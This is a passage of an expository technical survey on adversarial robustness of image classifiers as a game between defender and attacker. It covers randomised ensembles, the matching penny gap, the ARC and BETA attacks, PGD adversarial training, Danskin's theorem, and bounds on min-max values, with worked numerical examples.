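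A more constructive version of this result comes from Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. They take any random classifier for two classes and build deterministic ones from it. Let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers "positive" on input x. For each threshold α between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers "positive" exactly when h(x) is greater than α. Then

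adversarial risk of h ≥ average over α of [ adversarial risk of the classifier with threshold α ].

The random classifier's performance is an average over deterministic classifiers, one for each threshold, so at least one of them must do at least as well as the random one.

The proof works because a single change to the input is the attacker's best move against every threshold. On a negative input, the only mistake is to answer "positive", so the attacker moves the input to the reachable point where h is highest, say 0.7. The random classifier is wrong there with probability 0.7. Every classifier with a threshold below 0.7 is also wrong there, and no reachable point makes a classifier with a higher threshold answer "positive". The attack therefore succeeds against 70% of the thresholds. For a positive input, the attacker looks for the lowest h.

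In the three-point example, an even mixture of f1 and f2 outputs "positive" with probability 1/2 for inputs below -1/2 or above 1/2, and never for inputs in between. Setting a threshold below 1/2 on this probability gives the classifier that gets all the unaltered data right and has an adversarial risk of 1. Any other threshold gives "always negative", with an adversarial risk of 1/2. These two risks average 3/4, which is the mixture's adversarial risk. Thresholding the mixture of the first two classifiers in the table therefore produces the third.

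When the random classifier picks one of M fixed classifiers, a threshold turns it into a weighted vote, which runs all M and answers "positive" if enough of them do, by weight. When it adds random noise to the input, a threshold gives a form of randomised smoothing, a known method that labels an input by how the classifier responds to many noisy copies of it. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that mixing a finite number of classifiers cannot help if the hypothesis class already contains every union and intersection of its "positive" regions. The "positive" regions of f1 and f2 don't overlap, so their intersection is empty, which corresponds to a classifier that always answers "negative".

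The results are compatible because each makes a different assumption about the players.

| Source | Defender may choose | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Classifiers for two classes, with a continuous score | Deterministic, pays for changes | No pure equilibrium |
| Meunier and colleagues | A mixture from any class | May randomise, pays nothing | Zero gap |
| Pydi and Jog | Almost any region, two classes | May choose any distribution within reach | Pure equilibrium |
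| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues | Thresholds of a random classifier, two classes | Knows the odds, pays nothing | A deterministic classifier does as well |

Because the result allows "almost any region", the deterministic classifier that is as good as the mixture may be outside the class that a developer can train. It may also be slower to run. For example, a vote among ten networks runs all ten on every input, while a random draw runs only one.

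### The matching penny gap

A developer confined to a given class needs to know how much mixing within that class would help. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact formula. They name its main component after matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match. Similarly, an attacker facing a random classifier may be able to fool any one member of the mixture but have to guess which one the defender will draw.

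For a given input, let V be the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker can fool with some permitted change, using a different change for each if necessary. Let S be the largest total probability that it can fool with one change. The *matching penny gap* at that input is V − S, and

adversarial risk of the mixture = average adversarial risk of its members − average matching penny gap.

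If the attacker could see each draw, it would tailor its change to the classifier in use and succeed with probability V. The average of V over the data is therefore the average adversarial risk of the mixture's members. An attacker that can't see the draw must settle on one change, which succeeds with probability S, and the average of S over the data is the adversarial risk of the mixture. The matching penny gap therefore measures how much hiding the draw reduces the attacker's chance of success.

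In the three-point example, the attacker can fool either f1 or f2 at the negative point, but no single move fools both, so V = 1, S = 1/2 and the gap is 1/2. At the positive points, one move fools both, so the gap is zero. Half of the data is negative, so the average gap is 1/4 and the mixture's risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

A mixture beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. Adding a weak classifier to a strong one raises the average risk, so even a positive gap may be too small to make mixing worthwhile.

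Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give an example with linear classifiers, which divide the plane with a straight line. Half of the data is at (0, 1) and has label 1. The rest has label 0 and is split equally between (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2). The attacker can move any point a distance of up to 1. No line can protect the point with label 1 and more than one of the others, so the lowest adversarial risk for a single line is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3.

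Two lines reach this figure, one protecting the left-hand point and the other the right-hand point. Both can be fooled at the bottom point, but by different changes. The table shows the probability of a successful attack at each point. Its last two rows are for the deterministic classifiers that the threshold method produces from the mixture.

| Classifier | (0, 1), weight 1/2 | Left, weight 1/6 | Right, weight 1/6 | Bottom, weight 1/6 | Adversarial risk |
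|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Second line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Even mixture | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Label 1 if both lines agree on it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label 1 if either line gives it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Mixing lowers the risk from 1/3 to 1/4. The matching penny gap is 1/2 at the bottom point and zero elsewhere, so its average is 1/12, which equals the reduction in risk. But a deterministic rule that predicts "1" only where both lines do has no adversarial risk at all. Its "1" region is a wedge instead of a half-plane, so a developer limited to straight lines can't use it. Randomising removes only a quarter of the risk that this limit adds.

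Mixing classifiers can remove anywhere from none to all of the adversarial risk. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues place a single data point at the centre of a circle and treat every line that just touches the circle as the boundary of a classifier. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the point to where its line touches the circle, but each line touches at a different place, so no single move fools more than one. Each classifier therefore has an adversarial risk of 1, but a uniform mixture of them all has a risk of 0. By contrast, mixing never helps when the classifiers' "positive" regions are nested inside one another with parallel boundaries, because whenever the attacker can fool each of two classifiers, one change fools both.

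### More than two classes

The threshold argument works only for two classes, because it relies on there being only one wrong answer. With three or more, even a defender with an unlimited choice of classifiers can benefit from randomising. The simplest example has three equally likely points from three different classes. The attacker can move any two of them to a common location but cannot bring all three together. A deterministic classifier must give one answer at each common location, so it can protect at most one point, and its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. A random classifier can give each of the two possible answers there with probability 1/2, which reduces the risk to 1/2.

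Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, turn this into a general calculation for data made up of finitely many points. Two points conflict if they belong to different classes and the attacker can move both to the same place. A deterministic classifier can protect a set of points only if no two of them conflict, so its best result is the heaviest such set. A random classifier can protect each point with some probability. Wherever several points can meet, the probabilities of their labels add up to at most 1, and so must their protection probabilities. Therefore

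benefit of randomising = greatest expected weight protected at random − greatest weight protected deterministically.

Suppose five equally likely points, each from its own class, form a ring in which only neighbours conflict. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of them, for a risk of 3/5, while a random one can protect each with probability 1/2, for a risk of 1/2. In a ring of four, randomness doesn't help, because a deterministic classifier can already protect half the points by protecting every other one.

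The benefit of randomizing can be much larger than 1/10. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct an example with K equally likely points, each in its own class, where the attacker can bring any two points together but never three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of the K points, while a random one can protect every point half the time. The benefit is at least 1/2 − 1/K, which approaches 1/2 as K grows. With ten classes, the best risk is 0.9 for a deterministic classifier and 0.5 for a random one.

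Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also identify three arrangements of points that allow a benefit from randomness. The first is a group in which every pair conflicts but the attacker can't bring the whole group together. The second is a ring with an odd number of points, at least five, and the third is such a ring with the conflicting and non-conflicting pairs swapped. The first arrangement can't occur if the attacker may change every pixel independently by up to ε, the usual rule for images, but odd rings can. With two classes, none of the three is possible. Even when one is present, the benefit depends on each point's weight, and they prove that checking whether the benefit reaches a given size is computationally hard in general.

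These constructed examples are weak evidence about photographs. If images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, no two conflict and an ideal deterministic classifier has no adversarial risk. Randomising could then help only by making up for the limits of real networks.

### What happened in experiments

Pinot and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10. Their random classifier, a mixture of two networks, labelled 55% of the images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that raises the loss. For the mixture, they adapted it to raise the average loss of the two networks.

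*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this attack on the average loss can miss a mixture's weaknesses. Suppose an input sits at (0, 0) and the attacker can move it a distance of 1. One classifier fails if the first coordinate reaches 0.9, and the other fails if the second does. Moving straight along one axis fools one classifier, so the attacker succeeds half the time. But the attack on the average loss targets a kind of average classifier, which the defender never uses. Starting from the unaltered input, it moves diagonally to about (0.71, 0.71), where both classifiers are still right.

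Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC that avoids this. It takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable, and looks for a change to the image that fools each one. It keeps a change only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. They then trained pairs of networks using Pinot and colleagues' method and tested them against both attacks. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly when the attacker can shift each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, or 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

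| Data and network | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, average-loss attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, the random pair looked about 15 points better than a single network under the earlier attack, but it was five points worse under ARC. Running the earlier attack for longer would not have revealed the problem. With random starting points and ten restarts, the pair's measured accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.0%, because the extra search found images that had a higher average loss but caused fewer mistakes.

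The reason for the failure is clearest in Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, which works out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let R₁ and R₂ be their adversarial risks, and let p be the share of inputs where the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change. Mixing helps if and only if

p > |R₁ − R₂|.

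If this holds, the best mixture uses each classifier with probability 1/2, and its adversarial risk is (R₁ + R₂ − p)/2. Otherwise, the defender should always use the better classifier.

When the defender shifts some probability from an even coin towards the better classifier, it gains in proportion to |R₁ − R₂|. But it also loses in proportion to p, because on that share of inputs the attacker now targets the classifier that has become more likely. The even coin is therefore best if p is larger than |R₁ − R₂|, while if p is smaller, the defender should keep shifting until it uses only the better classifier. In the example with two lines, p is 1/6 and both risks are 1/3, so the formula gives (1/3 + 1/3 − 1/6)/2 = 1/4.

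The two networks in the defence of Pinot and colleagues have very unequal adversarial risks. They train the first network in the usual adversarial way, and the second only on images altered to fool the first. The attacker can fool the second network on every image, so its adversarial risk is 1. With ResNet-20, the first network's risk is about 0.543, so p would have to exceed 0.457. Only the 54.3% of inputs on which the attacker can fool the first network can count towards p. For at least 84% of those, there would have to be no allowed change that fools both networks. That is unlikely in practice, because changes that fool one network often fool another.

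Another warning sign was that the search for the best mixture gave the first network a probability of about 0.9. With two classifiers, a unique best mixture must either weight them equally or use only one. If the second network contributed nothing under attack, the pair's accuracy would be about 0.9 × 45.7%, or 41.1%, which is close to the 40.7% measured with ARC.

Making the networks more different from one another doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each labelled about 87% of images correctly when the attacker had designed the changes for one of the others. But an even mixture of the three scored 43.4% under the average-loss attack and only 14.9% under ARC, because an attacker who aimed at several networks together could often find a change that fooled more than one.

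Meunier and colleagues trained their mixtures with a different algorithm, which attacks the current mixture as a whole, updates one network on the altered images, and occasionally adjusts the odds of choosing each network. They used up to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and kept the better of two runs for each set-up. The mixtures beat ordinary adversarial training by just over one percentage point under attack, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks, eight times with three and twelve times with four.

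Even that gain is uncertain, because they measured it with gradient-based attacks adapted to mixtures, and these attacks may have the weakness that ARC exposed. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues count this training method among those that Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 work showed to be inadequate. A better argument for random mixtures may be that they need little computation to run. In 2023 Dbouk and Shanbhag introduced a training method called BARRE, whose mixtures are about as robust as a larger adversarially trained network or a deterministic vote, but need only a fraction of the computation because each input passes through one small network.

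### An attacker who can try again

Adversarial risk counts the average result of one attempt. For a random classifier, that can be very different from the chance that an attacker eventually succeeds. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention a different kind of attacker, which Lucas and colleagues studied in 2023, who makes several independent attempts and needs only one to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is

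1 − (1 − s)ᴺ.

At s = 25%, at least one of two attempts succeeds about 44% of the time, at least one of five about 76%, and at least one of ten about 94%. To keep the chance of any success in ten attempts to 25%, the defender would have to limit each attempt's success rate to about 2.8%. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer for the same input, so repeating a failed attack against it fails again.

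Letting the attacker retry can reverse the ranking of two defences. In the example with two lines, the even mixture has an adversarial risk of 1/4 and a single line has 1/3. With two attempts, the attacker's chance of success against the mixture rises from 1/2 to 3/4 at each of the three vulnerable points. These points hold half of the data, so the mixture's overall risk becomes 3/8, which is higher than the single line's 1/3. The mixture's risk approaches 1/2 as the number of attempts grows. The single line's risk stays at 1/3 because that figure assumes the best possible attack on every point.

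With enough attempts, a mixture is never safer than its weakest member. The attacker can keep sending a change that fools one classifier until the defender draws that classifier, so it eventually succeeds on every input where at least one member is vulnerable. Adding a weak network at low odds only slightly reduces robustness to a single attempt, but a persistent attacker can eventually exploit all of that network's vulnerabilities.

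How much this matters depends on how much harm a single failure does. If a random classifier sorts millions of photographs and the developer cares about the overall error rate, the one-attempt figure matters most. If it guards a system that one harmful file can compromise, the attacker's eventual success matters more, unless the defender can detect or limit repeated attempts. The defender could also draw one classifier and keep it, so that sending the same input again gains nothing. But the attacker may then be able to infer from its outputs which classifier was drawn, which would leave the defender effectively playing a pure strategy.

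## Does training by turns reach the intended solution?

Training may fail to find a good defence even when one exists. Developers usually search by turns. They attack the current model, update it on the attacked inputs, and repeat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out the standard procedure in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It is meant to find the defender-first solution, the network with the lowest adversarial risk. Below, θ stands for the network's weights, z for an input, t for its label and δ for the attacker's change to the input.

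### Attack, then update

On CIFAR-10, one round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a small batch of training images and shift each pixel by a random amount within the limit, which is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.
2. Move every pixel by 2 in whichever direction raises the network's loss, and pull back any pixel that has passed the limit. Do this seven times.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and change the weights slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss on those images.
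4. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch.

The second step is projected gradient descent, or PGD, the attack that Pinot and colleagues adapted for mixtures. An attack that takes one large step instead of seven small ones needs less computation, but it approximates a best response poorly. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network against the one-step attack, it labelled 95.1% of images correctly under that attack and 0.0% under PGD. When trained against PGD, the same network labelled 50.0% correctly under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step version.

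PGD can also miss the worst change, because the loss is not concave in δ. To see how often this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The changes it found were far apart, but their losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that no attacker who relies on gradients will find changes with much higher loss. Their experiment can't rule out a rare, far more harmful change that gradients don't lead to.

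### Which way is down?

The third step treats the altered images as fixed, although the attacker will respond to the new weights. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1966 gives conditions under which this is legitimate. For a single input, write g(θ, δ) for the loss and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ. Suppose the set of allowed changes is compact and the gradient of g in θ exists and is continuous. Then the slope of φ in a direction h is

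φ′(θ; h) = max over the worst attacks δ* of h · ∇g(θ, δ*),

where the worst attacks are all those that reach the maximum at θ, and ∇ is the gradient in the weights. If there is only one worst attack, φ has the same gradient as the loss on that attack. A small enough step against this gradient therefore lowers the worst-case loss, even after the attacker responds.

Mądry and colleagues inferred that moving against the gradient at any worst attack lowers φ, even when several attacks tie for worst. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. The original proof established that moving along the gradient raises φ, but moving the opposite way may not lower it, because another attack may be the worst one in that direction.

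Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the attacker has two options:

loss under attack 1 = 1 + 2u + v,
loss under attack 2 = 1 − 2u + v.

At u = v = 0 both losses are 1. If the defender trains on attack 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (−0.2, −0.1). The loss under attack 1 falls to 0.5, but the loss under attack 2 rises to 1.3, so the worst-case loss increases. With a smaller learning rate η, it still rises by 3η. Lowering v alone would have reduced both losses.

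In the next round the attacker switches to attack 2, and the defender's update moves the weights to (0, −0.2), where both losses are 0.8. The two rounds together made progress, although the first did harm. This may be one reason adversarial training works better than the flaw in its justification suggests.

Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties have the same effect unless the steps are tiny. If attack 2 had started 0.01 below attack 1, the first update would still have raised the worst-case loss, to 1.29. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows that attacks on the same image from different starting points end far apart with similar losses, which suggests that near-ties are common.

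Latorre and colleagues propose an update called Danskin's Descent Direction, which follows the theorem as Danskin stated it. On CIFAR-10, it made networks robust faster than PGD training early on, but they found this only in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling signals inside a network). PGD training still did better with the more common ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they say current theory can't explain why.

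An attack that stops short of the maximum weakens the guarantee further. If PGD finds only a local maximum, Danskin's theorem applies to a smaller set of changes around it, so the update makes progress against those changes and perhaps no others. Jin and colleagues bound the damage when every attack comes within τ of the largest possible loss. Suppose the loss is smooth, and ℓ limits how fast its gradient can change. After T updates, if the defender picks at random one of the sets of weights it has passed through, the expected squared gradient of a smoothed version of φ is at most

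C/√(T + 1) + 4ℓτ,

where C depends on the starting point, the loss and the learning rate. More training shrinks the first term but not the second. With ℓ = 1 and τ = 0.01, the second term is 0.04, which allows a gradient of about 0.2 however long training lasts. Even a gradient of zero would mean only that no small change to the weights helps much, and a much better classifier might exist elsewhere. The bound doesn't require every update to lower φ, so the counterexample above doesn't contradict it.

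### Why simultaneous steps spiral outwards

In adversarial training, the attacker finishes its search before the defender moves. The result can be very different if both take one gradient step at the same moment. Let the loss be xy, where the defender chooses x and the attacker y. The point (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium, since a player facing zero can't change the loss. With a step size of η, the updates are

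new x = x − ηy, new y = y + ηx.

The table starts from (1, 0) and uses η = 0.5.

| Step | x | y | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 1.40 |

The players circle the equilibrium and drift away from it. The reason is that

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

so every step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². A smaller step size slows the spiral but never reverses it. If the attacker waits for the defender's new x before taking its own step, the distance stops growing, but the players still circle without getting any closer.

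One remedy, the extra-gradient method, is to look a step ahead. From (1, 0), the players first calculate that an ordinary step would take them to (1, 0.5). They then step from (1, 0) using the slopes at (1, 0.5), which takes them to (0.75, 0.5), 0.90 from the solution. This works for xy but not for every game. Cevher describes games only slightly different from xy in which gradient methods can settle into loops that contain no solution, though newer variants of the extra-gradient method can handle his examples.

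Now suppose x and y must both lie between −1 and 1, and the attacker always plays its best response, which is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. A defender who starts at 0.25 and takes steps of 0.1 moves to 0.15, then 0.05, and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05, close to the solution. But if the defender also jumps to its best response each time, it plays −1 when the attacker plays 1 and 1 when the attacker plays −1, so it keeps flipping between −1 and 1. Whether training gets near the solution can therefore depend on how far the defender moves before the attacker replies.

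### How step sizes encode the order of moves

Finding the best defender-first solution is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. Jin and colleagues therefore ask what a local search can find. A *local Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by a small change alone. For some δ > 0, and for all x and y within δ of x* and y*,

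f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*).

This definition takes no account of who moves first. In a *local minimax point*, the attacker can adjust after the defender moves:

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over y′ within h(δ) of y* of f(x, y′).

This must hold for every small enough δ and all x and y within δ of x* and y*. The function h limits how far the attacker can move in reply, and h(δ) must shrink to zero as δ does. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but the converse is false.

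Jin and colleagues' example is f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y². At (0, 0) the loss is zero. If the attacker stayed at y = 0, the defender could lower the loss to −x² by moving, so (0, 0) is not a local Nash equilibrium. But if the defender moves to x, the attacker can reply with y = 5x/2, which makes the loss

−x² + (25/2)x² − (25/4)x² = (21/4)x².

This is never negative, so a defender who expects the reply stays at zero, and (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

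Whether gradient training settles at (0, 0) depends on the step sizes. If both players step at once and the attacker's step size is γ times the defender's, then for small steps the result is much the same as letting the attacker take γ steps for each of the defender's. Close to (0, 0), the defender's own term −x² pushes the pair (x, y) away and the attacker's term −y² pulls it back. If time is measured so that the attacker moves at a fixed speed, the pair's distance from (0, 0) grows at an average rate of 1/γ − 1, which is negative when γ is greater than 1. The pair therefore spirals inwards at γ = 2 and outwards at γ = 1/2. A larger step size has roughly the same effect as letting the attacker move second, because the attacker has mostly finished replying before the defender moves far.

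As γ grows without limit, the points where training can settle become exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the loss has no curvature in some direction for the attacker. This match does not hold at any fixed γ. The game xy is a degenerate case because its loss is a straight line in y, and no value of γ stops the circling. Unlike this model, adversarial training starts each attack afresh instead of continuing from the last one.

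The best defender-first solution may not be a local minimax point. With the loss 0.2xy − cos y, the defender does best at x = 0, where the attacks y = π and y = −π tie with a loss of 1. The slope in x is about 0.63 under one attack and −0.63 under the other, so training on either attack moves the defender away from x = 0. This happens because the attacks tie, and the same kind of tie prevents Danskin's theorem from giving a single gradient.

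### When training keeps changing its mind

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, found the flipping behaviour in a simple classification game that has an equilibrium. The labels are 1 and −1. Each input is a list of features, and feature i averages μᵢ for inputs labelled 1 and −μᵢ for the rest. Given the label, the features are independent. The attacker can shift each feature by up to ε. A feature is *robust* if |μᵢ| is larger than ε, and *non-robust* otherwise, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average. The defender picks the weights w of a linear classifier and pays

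average of max(0, 1 − t w·(z + δ)) + (λ/2)|w|²,

where the last term penalises large weights.

A non-robust feature might average 0.01 for label 1, with ε set to 0.02. If the classifier gives it a positive weight, the attacker shifts it down by 0.02, to an average of −0.01. A defender who trains fully on this data learns a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the feature up by 0.02, to an average of 0.03, and the defender learns a positive weight again. In each round, the attack itself makes the feature informative. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features, the penalty λ is large enough, the features' variances are bounded, and ε is more than twice each non-robust feature's average.

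The game nevertheless has a pure Nash equilibrium, so the duality gap is zero. At the equilibrium in their proof, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by just enough to make its average zero. The feature then says nothing about the label, so the defender gives it no weight, and with no weight on it the attacker has nothing to gain from a different shift. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all non-robust features. (The attacker here pays nothing for its changes, unlike the one for which Pinot and colleagues ruled out a pure equilibrium.)

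A defender can find this classifier by taking the attacker's reply into account while it trains. For a linear classifier the worst attack has a formula: shift each feature by ε against the sign of its weight, so as to push every input towards the wrong side. Substituting it into the loss gives

average of max(0, 1 − t w·z + ε Σ|wᵢ|) + (λ/2)|w|².

On average, a weight wᵢ on a non-robust feature helps the classifier by at most |μᵢwᵢ|, while the attack hurts it by ε|wᵢ|, which is at least as much. Balcan and colleagues call minimising this loss *optimal adversarial training* and prove that it gives non-robust features zero weight.

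They compared optimal adversarial training with training by turns on synthetic data. One robust feature gave the right label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust features each had a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The perturbation limit, ε, was 0.02. Training by turns produced a classifier that labelled all unaltered inputs correctly but no attacked ones. Optimal adversarial training produced 70% accuracy on both, the most that the robust feature allows.

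They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones while an attacker could change each pixel by up to 64/255 of its range. After ten rounds of five gradient steps each, accuracy under attack was about 80% with optimal adversarial training and 20% with training by turns. When the defender took only one gradient step per round, the two methods scored about the same. With two steps, the accuracy of training by turns fell by about 10 percentage points, and with three it fell by almost 20.

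Danskin's theorem explains this result, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising. Where the worst attack is unique, the first step after an attack is a gradient step on the worst-case loss. Any further steps in the same round respond to an attack that the attacker would no longer choose. Mądry and colleagues' procedure takes one step per attack, so the result is stronger evidence against fitting each batch of attacks too closely than against standard adversarial training.

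Gradient-based training reaches the intended solution in some settings. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) studied a linear classifier on two classes that a straight boundary can separate, where the attacker can move each input only a limited straight-line distance. They proved that the classifier's direction converges to the one with the largest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training point.

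### Remembering more than the latest attack

The flipping defender trains only on the most recent attack and forgets the ones before. It could instead write down a finite list of attacked data distributions and look for the strategy with the lowest loss on the worst of them. If there are also finitely many classifiers, this is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently:

minimise v, subject to Σₖ pₖLₖⱼ ≤ v for every distribution j,

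where pₖ is the probability of using classifier k and Lₖⱼ is its loss on distribution j. In the filter game this gives the 4/11 mixture and a value of 0.418, with no cycling.

For a linear classifier with the loss that Balcan and colleagues use, mixing is unnecessary because the loss is convex in the weights. Suppose the list holds the two attacks on the non-robust feature, which give it averages of −0.01 and 0.03. If the attacker uses them with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, the overall average is

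0.75 × (−0.01) + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0,

and the defender has no reason to put weight on the feature.

The guarantee covers only the listed distributions and mixtures of them. An attacker with more options may do better, so the value v may understate the loss in the full game. The developer can add each new attack to the list and solve again, but the list of useful attacks on an image classifier could be very long. The defender's side is also a problem for neural networks, because there are infinitely many possible networks and the loss isn't convex in their weights.

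### Should both sides use the same loss?

So far the attacker has tried to raise the same loss that the defender tries to lower. The developer usually cares about the number of mistakes, but gradient methods can't optimize that number directly, because the error on each input jumps from 0 to 1 as the input crosses the decision boundary. Both sides therefore use a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitute suits the defender but not the attacker. With suitable scaling, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits the number of mistakes, but raising it doesn't necessarily cause any.

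They illustrate this with two possible outcomes of an attack. With ten classes and numbers filled in, the example looks like this.

| | Correct label | Strongest rival | Cross-entropy | Rival minus correct | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | −0.01 | No |
| Outcome B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.02 | Yes |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers outcome A, in which the network gives the right answer with low confidence, even though B would cause a mistake. Maximising the wrong answer's lead over the right one makes the attacker choose B instead.

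Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that the usual training loses all guarantees of robustness. If the largest cross-entropy over every allowed change to an image were below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct label would always have a probability above 1/2 and no attack could succeed. But attacks still fool adversarially trained networks on about half of CIFAR-10. On those images, the worst-case cross-entropy is at least ln 2, and reducing it may not reduce the number of mistakes.

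In their alternative, the attacker maximises the margin by which any wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's, and the defender minimises cross-entropy on the input the attacker finds. The attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong label and keeps the change with the largest margin. If the searches are exact, BETA finds a mistake whenever one exists. The defender still commits first, so this is a Stackelberg game. It isn't zero-sum because the two sides optimise different quantities, although the attacker still wants to cause mistakes that the defender wants to prevent.

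Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with BETA and with PGD. The table shows the percentage of images that the final network and the best network saved during training labelled correctly. They chose the best network using separate data. APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

| Training | Unaltered, final | PGD, best | PGD, final | APGD, best | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
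| PGD, 10 steps | 83.2 | 45.9 | 39.5 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.3 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 81.7 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

The networks differ mainly late in training. The PGD-trained network shows robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images peaks and then falls as training continues, while the BETA-trained networks barely decline. A developer who keeps the best saved network gains little from BETA at ten steps. The size of the late decline depends on the test, as the PGD-trained network loses 6.5 points under PGD but only 1.7 under APGD. BETA also needs more computation, because with ten classes it runs nine searches per image where PGD runs one.

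BETA did well as a test of trained networks. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, its results came within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. BETA used 30 steps from one starting point, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts.

Training against a better attack isn't guaranteed to converge. For two-class problems, Robey and colleagues point to a method by Mianjy and Arora that has convergence guarantees and whose attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists as future work a convergence analysis of BETA and the question of how much data BETA training needs.

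## How large is the gap, and how can it be measured?

Testing a single trained defence produces one number, but the min-max and max-min values depend on every available defence and attack. One test can therefore at most bound one of these values, and which bound it gives depends on what the tester held fixed.

### What each test bounds

A tester can find a lower bound on the max-min and min-max values by fixing the attacker's strategy and working out the defender's best reply. In the filter game, an attacker who sends a or b with equal chance causes an expected loss of 0.45 against filter A and 0.4 against filter B, so the defender's best reply is B, with an expected loss of 0.4. An attacker who goes first can choose this strategy, so the max-min value is at least 0.4 when the attacker may randomise. The min-max value is never lower than the max-min value, so it is also at least 0.4.

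A tester can instead fix the defence and prove a limit on its loss under every attack. Filter B never loses more than 0.6, and a defender who goes first can always choose it, so the min-max value is at most 0.6. A proof that B never loses more than 0.7 would still give a valid but looser limit.

Most published tests do neither. They run some attacks against one defence and report the worst result, which is a lower limit only on that defence's worst case.

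| Test in the filter game | Result | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Even mixture of attacks, defender's best reply | 0.4 | Max-min value with a random attacker (0.418), from below |
| Proof that covers every attack on filter B | 0.6 | Min-max value without mixing (0.6), from above |
| Attack b tried on filter B | 0.2 | Worst case of filter B (0.6), from below |
| Attack b tried on filter A | 0.8 | Worst case of filter A (0.8), from below |

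The last two results fall on either side of the min-max value, so neither would help someone who didn't already know it.

The limit in the first row requires the defender's true best reply. If a developer trained a filter against the even mixture and training settled on A, the measured loss would be 0.45, which can't be a lower limit on the game's mixed value because that value is 0.418. Training a network against a fixed attack has the same problem, because a better network might exist. A valid lower limit requires an argument that covers every classifier the defender could choose.

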